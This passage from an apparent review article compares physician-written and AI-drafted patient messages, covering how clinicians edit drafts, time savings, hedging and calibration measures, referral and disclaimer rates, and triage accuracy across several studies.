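That result looks better when compared with the result for a human draft. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician gave a saving of 24%. The colleague's reply covered only 25% of what the second clinician wanted to say, though there was slightly less to delete. Some of the editing that drafts need therefore comes from differences between clinicians. A better general model would not remove that editing, but a model that had learned a particular clinician's habits might.

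The press release goes further than the paper. The hospital was not using AI drafts for live messages, and nobody timed any editing, but the release describes a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies and reports that physicians may spend more time editing than they would writing. The 146,000 conversations it mentions are real exchanges between patients and clinicians, nearly all of which served as training data. The "ChatGPT" in the release is GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that others can download and run. Near the end, the release does state that the team has not yet studied editing time.

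### One draft, line by line

Tai-Seale and colleagues published an example in which a physician cut a draft reply from 103 words to 59. The patient had written about a knee and an elbow.

| What GPT-4 wrote | What the physician did |
|---|---|
| It is glad that the knee pain has improved. | Kept the sentence word for word. |
| "Regarding your elbow pain", it is important to discuss the symptoms and the best course of action. | Kept the first four words, then wrote that x-rays probably wouldn't show much unless the patient had had a fall or an impact. |
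| An x-ray or physical therapy may be necessary, which they can decide at the appointment. | Dropped the physical therapy and asked the patient to come for a good examination before having any x-rays. |
| No test results are available yet. | Deleted it. |
| Results will appear in the portal. | Deleted it. |
| The patient should schedule another appointment to discuss any further concerns. | Deleted it. |

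The physician's version was shorter than GPT-4's draft only because the physician deleted the last three sentences, which totaled 47 words. The part about the elbow grew slightly, from 42 words to 46, and its content changed. GPT-4 had listed two options and put off the decision, while the physician gave an opinion about x-rays and a reason for it.

In another of the paper's examples, the physician's reply was 173 words long and GPT-4's draft was 160. The physician kept the draft's good wishes about the Fourth of July and a trip to Thailand, but rewrote the medical content. The draft included an offer to prescribe a new dose. The physician was worried that the dose was rather high and that the patient could not split it, and asked what the patient thought. The draft also included a promise to check the records for any tests due. The physician had already checked and thought none were needed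 before the appointment.

Three examples can't show what physicians usually do, but they fit the comments that Tai-Seale and colleagues collected from the 52 physicians in the trial. Some disliked the tone, and one found the drafts "too nice and wordy". Another liked the empathy and felt better sending such messages. One physician complained that the drafts "always recommended scheduling an appointment", which was of little use to patients with several illnesses and difficult circumstances who needed help urgently. Another welcomed these recommendations, because clinicians can feel pressure to handle everything by message.

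### When the edited reply stays close to the draft

The physician with the elbow patient changed nearly everything, but doctors in a 2023 experiment in Boston changed much less. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 100 questions from imaginary cancer patients, and an oncologist corrected them to make them realistic. Six radiation oncologists first answered questions themselves, as they would in their clinics, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them fit to send.

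The replies doctors wrote from scratch averaged 34 words, about a fifth the length of GPT-4's drafts, which averaged 169. When doctors edited those drafts, the replies still averaged 160 words.

The content followed the same pattern. Two other physicians checked all the replies for ten kinds of content. The doctors' own replies were more likely to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to explain what the doctor would do next. The drafts were more likely to include long explanations, advice on self-care and instructions on what to do if things changed. The content of the edited replies differed clearly from that of the doctors' own replies but not significantly from that of the drafts.

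Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted GPT-4's assessment rather than using the draft to express their own. Agreement between doctors on the content of their replies also rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The drafts may have made care more consistent, but doctors who lightly edit the same text will agree whether or not it is right. The replies may instead resemble the drafts because doctors kept correct material, such as a paragraph about managing side effects, that they would not have taken the time to type themselves.

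Some of the drafts were dangerous. The oncologists made 156 assessments of what might happen if a patient received a draft unedited. They saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of these (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or didn't make the urgency clear. These are percentages of assessments, and some drafts were assessed by two doctors, so the share of dangerous drafts could be somewhat different.

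Doctors can prevent this harm only if they notice the problem. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts entirely unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). All but one physician sent at least one message with an error, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

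Both experiments gave the doctors a draft every time and asked them to work on it. In real inboxes, doctors can ignore the drafts and usually do so.

### Which drafts clinicians use, and what the edits cost

In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of their AI drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. Better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while clinical support staff preferred more empathetic ones. Very few drafts are ready to send. At one site covered in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), clinicians used 17.5% of drafts, and used only 2.6% with little or no editing.

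Use was much higher in a Dutch hospital, where clinicians started from the draft 58% of the time. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) found that when clinicians kept more than a tenth of a draft, they typically kept about 86% of its words. Clinicians there seem to have either kept most of a draft or discarded nearly all of it.

Clinicians' edits depend partly on where they work. *Editing with AI* followed nine ophthalmologists as they answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. One of their main tasks was adapting generic answers to Indian practice and patients' expectations there. Instructing the model to make the changes took less effort than editing by hand but introduced errors.

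Drafts save little time, if any. At UC San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues compared 10,679 replies from physicians with and without access to drafts. Access was associated with 21.8% more time spent reading, probably because physicians read the draft as well as the message, and with replies that were 17.9% longer. Time spent replying fell by 5.9%, which was not statistically significant. The Dutch clinicians wrote faster when they used a draft, but spent the time they saved on extra reading.

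NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving in the New York study at about 20 seconds per message. But the software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, and reviewing drafts takes time even when clinicians don't use them. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarises a study in which clinicians replied faster when they used a draft, but adopting the tool was associated with longer turnaround times and no drop in after-hours work.

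These results can all be true, because clinicians choose which drafts to use. They are likely to choose the ones for simple messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway. Comparing replies written with and without drafts then makes the tool appear to save more time than it does. Tai-Seale and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing clinicians who had access to the tool with those who didn't.

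*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) describes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues. Physicians spent the most time per message on those that involved clinical interpretation, such as what a result means. Scheduling corrections took the most time in total because there were so many of them. These should be easier to prevent, since a model with access to the clinic's calendar could avoid many of them, whereas interpretation needs a clinician.

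### Health workers in Lagos, with and without ChatGPT

Clinicians also use chatbots without hospital software. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers in Lagos to answer 15 common questions about pregnancy, newborns, family planning and sexually transmitted infections. Each person answered every question twice, first with their usual resources and then with ChatGPT's help, for a total of 1,080 replies. The paper appeared in November 2026, but the replies are from March 2024 and the model was GPT-3.5, so they are weak evidence about current chatbots.

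With ChatGPT, the replies grew from about 75 words to 120, and their reading grade rose from 11.8 to 13.4. Their positivity did not change significantly, whereas in New York the drafts were more positive than the clinicians' replies.

Four clinicians rated the replies without knowing which were written with ChatGPT, and scored those higher on all six measures, including accuracy, safety and empathy. Eight women who used the health service that ran the study compared a sample of the replies in pairs. They trusted the ones written with ChatGPT more in 60.0% of comparisons and found them easier to understand in 57.6%, despite their higher reading grade. However, six of the eight women had university degrees, so other patients might have found the replies harder to understand.

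ChatGPT's help mattered most for the workers with the least training. When a community health extension worker had written the replies, the women found the version with ChatGPT more caring in 75.0% of comparisons. For doctors the figure was 51.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. How much a model changes a reply seems to depend a good deal on how the person writes without it.

The order of the tasks may have exaggerated the benefit. Everyone first answered without ChatGPT, so they had already thought about each question by the time they used it, but they may also have been tired by then. The researchers also gave no instructions about how much of ChatGPT's text to keep, and the published comparison doesn't separate replies that workers wrote after consulting ChatGPT from those they mostly copied.

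### Replies with two authors

This makes it harder to say what the correct answer to "AI or doctor?" would be. In the reply about the new dose, GPT-4 wrote the holiday greetings and the physician wrote the discussion of the medicine. A reader who judged the reply by its pleasantries and one who judged it by its medical reasoning could reach opposite conclusions, and both would be partly right. Software that assigns one label to a whole message has the same problem.

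Disclosure doesn't show how much of a reply came from the draft. At UC San Diego, physicians who kept one full sentence of a draft sent patients the same line about automatic generation as physicians who kept most of it. A record of how much of the draft was kept, or which sentences, would be more useful. Hospitals that save both the draft and the final message could work this out, as the Dutch researchers did.

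Mixed authorship also affects research on style, because recent portal messages collected as examples of doctors' writing may include sentences by GPT-4. Messages from before ChatGPT's release avoid the problem, but they grow less representative every year. Clinicians at hospitals that don't offer drafts can still consult a chatbot on their own. Ten of the 36 health workers in Lagos had used ChatGPT for medical purposes before the study began.

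## Hedging: who sounds more certain, and with what reason

In the toothpick exchange on r/AskDocs, the physician sounded less sure than ChatGPT about where the toothpick was, which was reasonable for someone who couldn't examine the patient. Researchers have since counted hedges in larger sets of replies, but their results conflict, and many of the results depend on the length of the replies.

### Why doctors hedge

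Doctors often hedge because they don't know the answer yet. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who use software that listens to a visit and drafts the medical note. One said that clinicians have to write that neuropathy (nerve damage) is "likely due to" diabetes, rather than "due to" it, because there are always other possibilities. Others wanted the wording to distinguish diagnoses confirmed by tests from those still open.

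Doctors who answer in writing also can't examine the patient. Ayadi prints an exchange from the consultation site HealthCareMagic in which a patient had severe toothache, but a dentist had found nothing wrong. The physician wrote that the pain "may very well be related to your sinusitis". An examination might have allowed a firmer answer.

Doctors also hedge to protect themselves. One clinician whom Guo and colleagues interviewed writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as "medico-legal protection" in case the diagnosis turns out differently. A doctor could write this about a patient who almost certainly doesn't have lupus. Doctors' hedges therefore reflect both real doubt and self-protection, so a language model that hedged as often as doctors would not necessarily be well calibrated.

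Patients may also misread a hedge. In some of the consultations in *How Uncertainty Is Talked About in Language Discordant and Concordant Health Consultations*, it was unclear whether patients understood clinicians' words for uncertainty as intended.

### Counting hedges in two replies

Here are two invented replies to a patient with a headache. The first is in a clinician's style:

> This is likely a tension headache. Take paracetamol tonight and rest. Drink some water. It may last two days. Call us if it gets worse.

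The second is more like a chatbot's:

> I'm sorry you have such a painful headache. The pressure around your forehead suggests a tension headache, which many people get after a stressful week. Resting in a quiet, dark room and drinking water may ease the pain. If the headache gets worse, it could be a sign of something more serious.

The clinician's hedges are "likely" and "may". The chatbot's are "suggests", "may" and "could".

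| | Clinician | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 25 | 60 |
| Sentences | 5 | 4 |
| Hedges in the whole reply | 2 | 3 |
| Sentences with a hedge | 40% | 75% |
| Hedges per 100 words | 8 | 5 |

Which writer seems more cautious depends on the measure. The chatbot's reply contains more hedges and a larger share of hedged sentences, but fewer hedges for its length. Its sentences average 15 words, compared with the clinician's 5, so each one has more room for a hedge.

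The figures also don't show what each hedge is about. The clinician hedges the diagnosis, while one of the chatbot's hedges is about whether rest and water will help, which matters much less. Software that searches for listed words miscounts some of them, for example by treating the "may" in "you may take two tablets" as a hedge. Hedge counts exclude advice to see a professional, which appeared in 85% of the model replies in *Curbside Chatbots* (2026).

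### Do small models sound too sure?

Ayadi used 200 questions from HealthCareMagic, covering several kinds of complaint and divided equally between men and women. Three small open models answered them: Llama-3.1-8B, a general model; Mistral-7B; and JSL-MedMNX-7B, a version of Mistral with extra medical training. The prompt described each model as an "experienced, empathetic, and professional physician" giving remote advice.

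The complexity ratio is the number of subordinate clauses divided by the number of main clauses. "Take two tablets" is a main clause, and "which helps to reduce fever" is a subordinate one. If we count only subordinate clauses with their own subject and verb, the clinician's headache reply above has a ratio of 1/5, or 0.2, and the chatbot's has a ratio of 4/4, or 1.0.

The certainty score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a neural network that other developers trained to detect uncertain wording. The network builds on BERTweet, a language model trained on Twitter posts, so it may be less reliable on medical prose. The contradiction rate is the share of a model's claims that contradict the physician's reply. Software compares each claim with that reply and labels it as agreement, a harmless addition or a contradiction.

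| | Physicians | JSL-MedMNX | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a hedge | about 26% | about 26% | 37.6% | not given |
| Complexity ratio | 0.94 | 1.24 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| Certainty score | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Claims contradicting the physician | – | 3.05% | 2.74% | 6.43% |

The physicians wrote the simplest sentences. Ayadi argues that the models' extra clauses bury the important advice, but did not test this on readers. Some subordinate clauses are useful. "Go to hospital if you can't keep fluids down" has a higher ratio than "Go to hospital", but the patient needs the extra clause to know when to go. Mistral's long sentences may also have inflated its share of hedged sentences, as in the headache example.

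Ayadi concludes that general models adopt an "unearned authoritative tone". The scores offer little direct support for this, because no model scored higher than the physicians for certainty. JSL-MedMNX matched them, Llama was slightly below them and Mistral was well below. Ayadi compares Mistral to an "anxious intern" and criticises it for hedging too much.

A better argument for the conclusion is that Llama sounded about as sure as the physicians, yet contradicted them more than twice as often as Mistral did. If those contradictions were errors, Llama sounded surer than it should have. But the certainty score is an average over everything Llama wrote, so Llama might have hedged its incorrect claims and stated its correct ones firmly. Ayadi could have checked this by scoring the contradicting claims separately, but gives only one detailed example.

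In that example, a boy with a "lung infection" had a high fever for five days and a cough that persisted despite an antibiotic, an antihistamine and decongestant nose drops. The physician replied that coughs and colds are "viral 95% of the times" and recommended gentler saline drops and a dose of paracetamol. Llama described the antibiotic as effective and recommended continuing all the current medicines. But the physician hadn't examined the boy either, and a general figure about coughs and colds may not apply to a child with a five-day fever. The physician may well have been right, but the conflict between the two replies doesn't establish that.

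The whole contradiction rate rests on the assumption that the physician's reply is correct, so there is no physician error rate to compare with how certain the physicians sound. A second physician's answers to the same 200 questions, checked by the same software, would show how often doctors normally contradict each other. They might do so often, since clinicians' replies to the same message overlapped little in the work of Seegmiller and colleagues, although that may reflect omissions rather than contradictions.

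The prompt may also have affected the tone, because it told the model to write as an experienced physician.

Ayadi's paper acknowledges that its results may not apply to ChatGPT. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence on US medical exam questions differed from its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on average. The gap was less than 10 points for GPT-4o and more than 30 for GPT-3.5, the model that wrote the 2023 forum replies. Newer versions of ChatGPT may therefore be much better calibrated than the early one.

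### Therapists and larger models

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models. It put each of 845 questions from Counsel Chat, a public site where licensed therapists answer mental health questions, to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B three times, with no special instructions.

They report the differences as rank-biserial correlations. For a randomly drawn pair of replies, one by a model and one by a therapist, the correlation is the chance that the model's reply has the higher value minus the chance that the therapist's does. A correlation of 1 means that the model's value is always higher, −1 means that the therapist's is always higher, and 0 means that neither tends to be higher.

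| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Hedge words | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| First-person words | −0.21 | −0.44 | −0.14 |
| Reading ease | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.71 |

All three models used more hedge words per reply than the therapists, but their replies were also much longer. Llama's replies were nearly always longer than the therapists' but contained only modestly more hedge words, so Llama may well have used fewer hedges per 100 words. The difference was much larger for ChatGPT, but without a count adjusted for length, it's hard to know whether ChatGPT was more cautious or just wrote more.

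The finding on first-person writing is more reliable, because therapists used more first-person words even though they wrote less. This may also affect the comparison of hedges. A therapist who writes "in my experience" presents the advice as one person's view, and a list of words like "possibly" and "may" would miss that kind of caution.

Wang and colleagues describe the models' replies as "more readable" in their abstract, but their results show the opposite. The therapists scored significantly higher than all three models on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher means easier. The introduction agrees with the results, so the abstract is almost certainly wrong. Burns and colleagues also found that ChatGPT and Gemini were harder to read than physicians.

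Giving both writers the same word limit is one way to remove the effect of length. Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to answer patients' questions about their hospital care from the medical record, in no more than 75 words. In the 20 cases they analysed for style, the models' answers and the clinicians' both averaged about 73 words. The models used 0.40 hedges per answer and the clinicians 0.50 (about 0.55 and 0.68 per 100 words), but the difference was not significant. The models' answers were still 3.2 grade levels harder to read than the clinicians'.

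This comparison is fairer than the others but very small. Over 20 answers, the averages amount to eight hedges by the models and ten by the clinicians, so only a large difference would have been detectable. The answers were also unusual because they referred to "the patient" in the third person, and because the writers had a hospital record that settled many of the facts, while a doctor replying to a stranger online has much more to be unsure about.

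### What clinicians change in AI-written notes

Clinicians' edits can also show whether a model's wording is too certain. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts of medical notes with the versions that clinicians signed. The notes were for the patient's record, not replies to patients. The sample contained 62,811 pairs of note sections from clinics in the University of California system, which was testing software from two companies.

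The clinicians left the hedging unchanged in about 90% of the sections they reworded. Of the 6,568 sections where they changed it, 3,440 (52%) became less certain, 2,516 (38%) became more certain, and the rest showed no overall shift. Dermatologists' edits leaned most strongly towards uncertainty, while endocrinologists' leaned towards certainty.

Hedges in the reworded passages rose 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381, but clinicians also made these passages about 43% longer. Based on the published averages, hedge density barely changed, from about 2.9 to 3.0 hedges per 100 words.

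The scoring of direction has a similar weakness. A section's score goes up when a clinician adds a term that signals uncertainty and down when they remove one. The word list has 386 terms for uncertainty and only 46 for certainty, so adding almost any text is more likely to raise the score than to lower it. The list also includes words like "if" and "or", which often don't express doubt.

Direct word swaps avoid this problem. Clinicians most often changed "likely" to "possibly", which they did 71 times, and they changed "likely" to "possible" another 20 times. Both changes clearly weaken the claim but leave the number of hedges the same. These numbers are tiny for a sample of this size, but they fit what clinicians told Guo and colleagues. One complained that after they said "possibly" during a visit, the AI wrote the diagnosis "as if it's definitive". Another said the draft treated a diagnosis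 as confirmed unless the clinician explicitly mentioned that tests were needed to confirm it.

The software sometimes drops a doctor's hedge when drafting a note, but this is weak evidence about chatbots' replies. A drafted note summarizes what the clinician said aloud, so an overconfident note is an inaccurate summary. When ChatGPT answers a patient directly, it has no clinician's words to summarize, and the model itself determines how much doubt to express.

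### Are the hedges in the right places?

A well-calibrated writer hedges more when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Counting hedges can't show whether a writer does this, because the hedges could be placed at random. Researchers also need to know which answers were right.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers group a model's answers by how confident it claimed to be, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 60 answers and gets 48 of them (80%) right. It is 70% confident in another 40 and gets 28 of them (70%) right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0:

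error = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 after each answer. The calibration error was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy, 90.4%, but an error of 0.094 because it was overconfident. Averaged across models, confidence was most reliable for questions about skin, with an error of 0.041, and least reliable for social and preventive medicine, with an error of 0.141.

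Results are worse in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, in which older models explained radiology findings to patients. The models' self-rated confidence was high for 88.4% of the most serious errors. The figure was 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 93.8% for GPT-4o mini.

Patients normally see words such as "likely" rather than confidence scores, and a model with the right number may still use the wrong word. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions, including some about cancer and severe drug reactions. The models had to describe both how likely the event was and how uncertain the prediction was. These can differ. A doctor may be sure an infection is unlikely because a test was negative, or may think it equally unlikely but have little evidence.

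The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1, mainly on whether stronger words went with higher numbers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, and no other model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. The models mostly used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the data showed. GPT-5.4's uncertainty score rose to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used a different measure of spread. The exact figure is therefore not very reliable, but the gap between the two tasks remained.

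The same hedge can also reflect different levels of confidence in different sets of questions. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the question repeatedly and checking how often the new answers contradicted it. They then calculated the average confidence behind each hedge, such as "I think", and used it to predict the model's confidence in other sentences with that hedge. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 within one set of questions and 0.26 when carried over to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12. A patient who learned what "probably" means in ChatGPT's answers about colds might therefore misjudge it in answers about chest pain. This method measures consistency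 rather than truth, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Hedges can still be informative. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports how often each wording was right when a system built on the Qwen model answered non-medical questions from its own knowledge.

| Wording | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% |
| No such wording | 1,758 | 58.7% |
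| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% |

Accuracy fell as the wording became less certain, as it should, but the system seldom expressed doubt. Most of its hedged answers were wrong. By these figures, it gave about 993 wrong answers in all, and only 141 of them, or 14%, included "I believe", "likely", "not sure" or "possibly".

Some evidence also links hedging to safer medical advice. *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026) covers 876 replies by three open models, including the Llama and Mistral sizes that Ayadi used. Replies with at least two hedges averaged 12.1 out of 15 for safety, compared with 9.8 for the others. None of the more hedged replies made an inappropriate diagnosis, compared with 9% of those with fewer hedges. If cautious wording itself raises the safety score, however, it accounts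 for part of the difference in scores. Adding "may" to a dangerous reply would also raise its hedge count without making the advice safer.

Scoring each reply against the needs of the particular case avoids that problem. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of tests for health conversations, has a category for whether a model expresses uncertainty appropriately when the case is ambiguous or the evidence weak (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) gives an example of case-specific scoring in which a user asks for a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. A reply loses ten points for claiming that the tea works as well as antidepressants, as the original model did. After training on scores of this kind, the model refused to give a definitive statement and separated the limited evidence that saffron helps from the claim that the tea can treat depression.

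## Referrals and disclaimers: when a reply sends the patient to a doctor

A user of r/AskDocs who had hit their head on a metal bar while running asked whether they needed to see a doctor. They had a lump, a headache and a sore neck. Ayers and colleagues printed a summary of the question with the physician's and ChatGPT's replies. The physician listed eight warning signs, including vomiting, confusion, a worsening headache and weakness in a limb, and told the user to "rush to the emergency room" if any of them appeared in the next 24 hours.

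ChatGPT began by advising the user to see a medical professional "to rule out any serious injuries" and later listed eight signs that called for prompt medical attention.

The physician gave a conditional referral, advice to seek care if something specific happens, so the patient can stay at home and watch for the signs. ChatGPT opened with a blanket referral, advice to seek care whatever happens. A patient who follows it would see a doctor anyway and would use the list only to decide how soon.

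ChatGPT's list of warning signs was at least as good as the physician's. It included seizures, slurred speech and clear fluid from the nose or ears, which the physician left out, and ChatGPT warned that symptoms can take days to appear. But it also suggested seeing a doctor for neck pain, which the user already had. The physician made a similar mistake by listing neck stiffness without explaining whether a sore neck counted.

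### Six exchanges side by side

A count by hand across the six exchanges that Ayers and colleagues printed shows who referred the patient and on what terms.

| Question | Physician | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Swallowed toothpick | Emergency room if a stomach ache develops | Health care provider if there are symptoms |
| Head injury | Emergency room if a warning sign appears | Professional evaluation, and prompt care if a warning sign appears |
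| Bleach in the eye | Poison control, as an option | Immediate care for significant pain, redness or vision changes, or if rinsing fails |
| Lump on the penis | First available appointment | Evaluation as soon as possible |
| Painful swelling and bleeding near the tailbone | Primary care or urgent care | Health care provider as soon as possible |
| Cough for three to four weeks | No referral | Health care provider if it has lasted a couple of weeks without improving |

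ChatGPT referred the patient in all six exchanges and the physicians did so in five, if poison control counts, so the presence of a referral barely helps tell their replies apart. The conditions attached to the referrals differ somewhat more. In the cough exchange, ChatGPT advised seeing a doctor if the cough lasted longer than a couple of weeks, which it already had.

The physicians also gave unconditional referrals for the lump and the swelling, but these look like judgements about the particular patient. For example, the physician who answered the question about swelling suspected an infected cyst. An unconditional referral is uninformative only if the writer would have given it to almost anyone, and we can't tell that from one reply.

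Six exchanges that researchers chose as examples can't show how often doctors refer people either. Larger comparisons of doctors and models offer only hints, which conflict. In the study by Ruben and colleagues, coders found that ChatGPT's forum replies did more to encourage follow-up than doctors' replies. In the Boston experiment by Chen and colleagues, however, the oncologists' own replies were more likely than GPT-4's drafts to tell the patient to come in. Both results are plausible, since an oncologist can offer an appointment and a forum volunteer can't. The evidence is too limited to show that chatbots generally refer patients more often than doctors do.

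### What 41 models advised

The evidence on how often models refer people is much better. In *Curbside Chatbots*, published in November 2026, Matthew Flathers and colleagues tested 41 models from eight developers. They wrote 19 mental-health cases, each in three versions: one from a clinician asking about a patient, one from a caregiver asking about someone close to them, and one from the patient. Each version came with five questions. One was open ("What would you recommend for this patient?"), and the others asked about medication, therapy, procedures and apps. Every model answered each question about each version three times, which produced 35,055 replies.

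| Who was asking | Replies with a referral | Replies with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 65.9% | 5.5% |
| Caregiver | 95.3% | 14.3% |
| Patient | 95.1% | 13.8% |
| All | 85.4% | 11.2% |

The study has no replies written by clinicians, so it can't show whether 95% is higher than a doctor's rate would be.

All 41 models recommended professional help less often when a clinician asked than when a patient or caregiver did. This makes sense, because a clinician asking about a patient is already the professional. But in the 17 cases that involved a disorder, the clinician's version of the question always named the diagnosis, while the patient's version named it in seven and the caregiver's in six. Part of the gap may therefore come from whether the question named the diagnosis rather than from who asked.

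The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also one of the 41 models, to code whether each reply recommended consulting a professional and whether it contained a disclaimer. Eight members of the research team then checked a test set of 200 replies, with two people coding each one.

They agreed with each other on disclaimers in 93% of replies and on referrals in 77%. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds. The human coders found a referral in 74% of the replies, and two people who ticked the box at random at that rate would agree fairly often:

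0.74² + 0.26² = 0.62

Their agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved, was therefore:

(0.77 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.39

The figure for disclaimers was 0.79.

GPT-5.6 Luna also identified referrals more often than people did, in 85% of replies compared with 74%. The true share across the whole study may therefore be closer to three quarters than to 85%.

The disagreement is understandable because the rule was broad. Coders had to tick the box whenever a reply encouraged the reader to involve a professional, and "your prescriber will monitor" was enough. One model's reply to a clinician described prompt referral to an eating-disorder programme as appropriate, but the coder left the box empty. The researchers had not yet clarified the rule, but it's still not obvious what "consult a professional" means when the reader is a professional.

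The coding does not separate conditional referrals from unconditional ones. It counts both "see a psychiatrist this week" and "talk to someone if this lasts another month" as referrals.

### Fewer disclaimers, but not fewer referrals

Disclaimers have become much rarer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models 500 medical questions based on common internet searches, putting each question to each model three times. They searched the answers for disclaimers such as "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

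| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The years are the models' release years; the researchers tested all the models between February and April 2025. The decline is clear, but the 2022 figure is a shaky starting point because it comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and that model's rate depended heavily on the subject. It gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety. The 2025 figure is an average of four models, two of which gave no disclaimers at all.

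The fall in disclaimers to 0.97% is consistent with the 85% referral rate in *Curbside Chatbots* because the studies counted different things. Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count advice to consult a physician as a disclaimer, because it does not describe the model's own limits. "Please show this rash to your doctor" is a referral in *Curbside Chatbots* but would not be a disclaimer in their study, so a model can stop giving disclaimers and still refer nearly everyone to a doctor.

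Some models do exactly that. These are the rates for replies to patients in *Curbside Chatbots*:

| Model | Referral | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 100% | 4% |

Referral rates in the table are nearly constant across the 41 models. The main exception is Mistral Small 4, which referred patients in only 62% of replies. Disclaimer rates, by contrast, range from 0% to 91%.

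Disclaimers have also not declined in every model family. Grok 3 gave none in the 2025 study, but Grok 4.6 gave them in 40% of its replies to patients in 2026. Some of this increase could be due to differences in the questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both studies tested, gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its mental-health answers in one and 13% in the other. Because results can differ this much between studies, a change in disclaimers is only convincing when the same study measured both the earlier and later rates.

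Sharma and colleagues consider the decline dangerous because patients may mistake a fluent answer for one that a clinician has approved. The worry is reasonable, but the disclaimers that models did give were poorly targeted. Across all years, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies. Unlike a disclaimer, a referral gives the patient something to act on, provided it goes to the patients who need it.

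### Do referrals go to the right patients?

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage is advising more. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these errors, although a missed emergency is usually much worse than an unnecessary appointment.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 invented cases, each in 16 variants (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department now.

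ChatGPT Health did badly with both the most and the least urgent problems. It advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 replies about emergencies (51.6%). It also advised seeing a doctor in 83 of 128 replies about problems that patients could manage at home (64.8%), though it never sent these patients to the emergency department.

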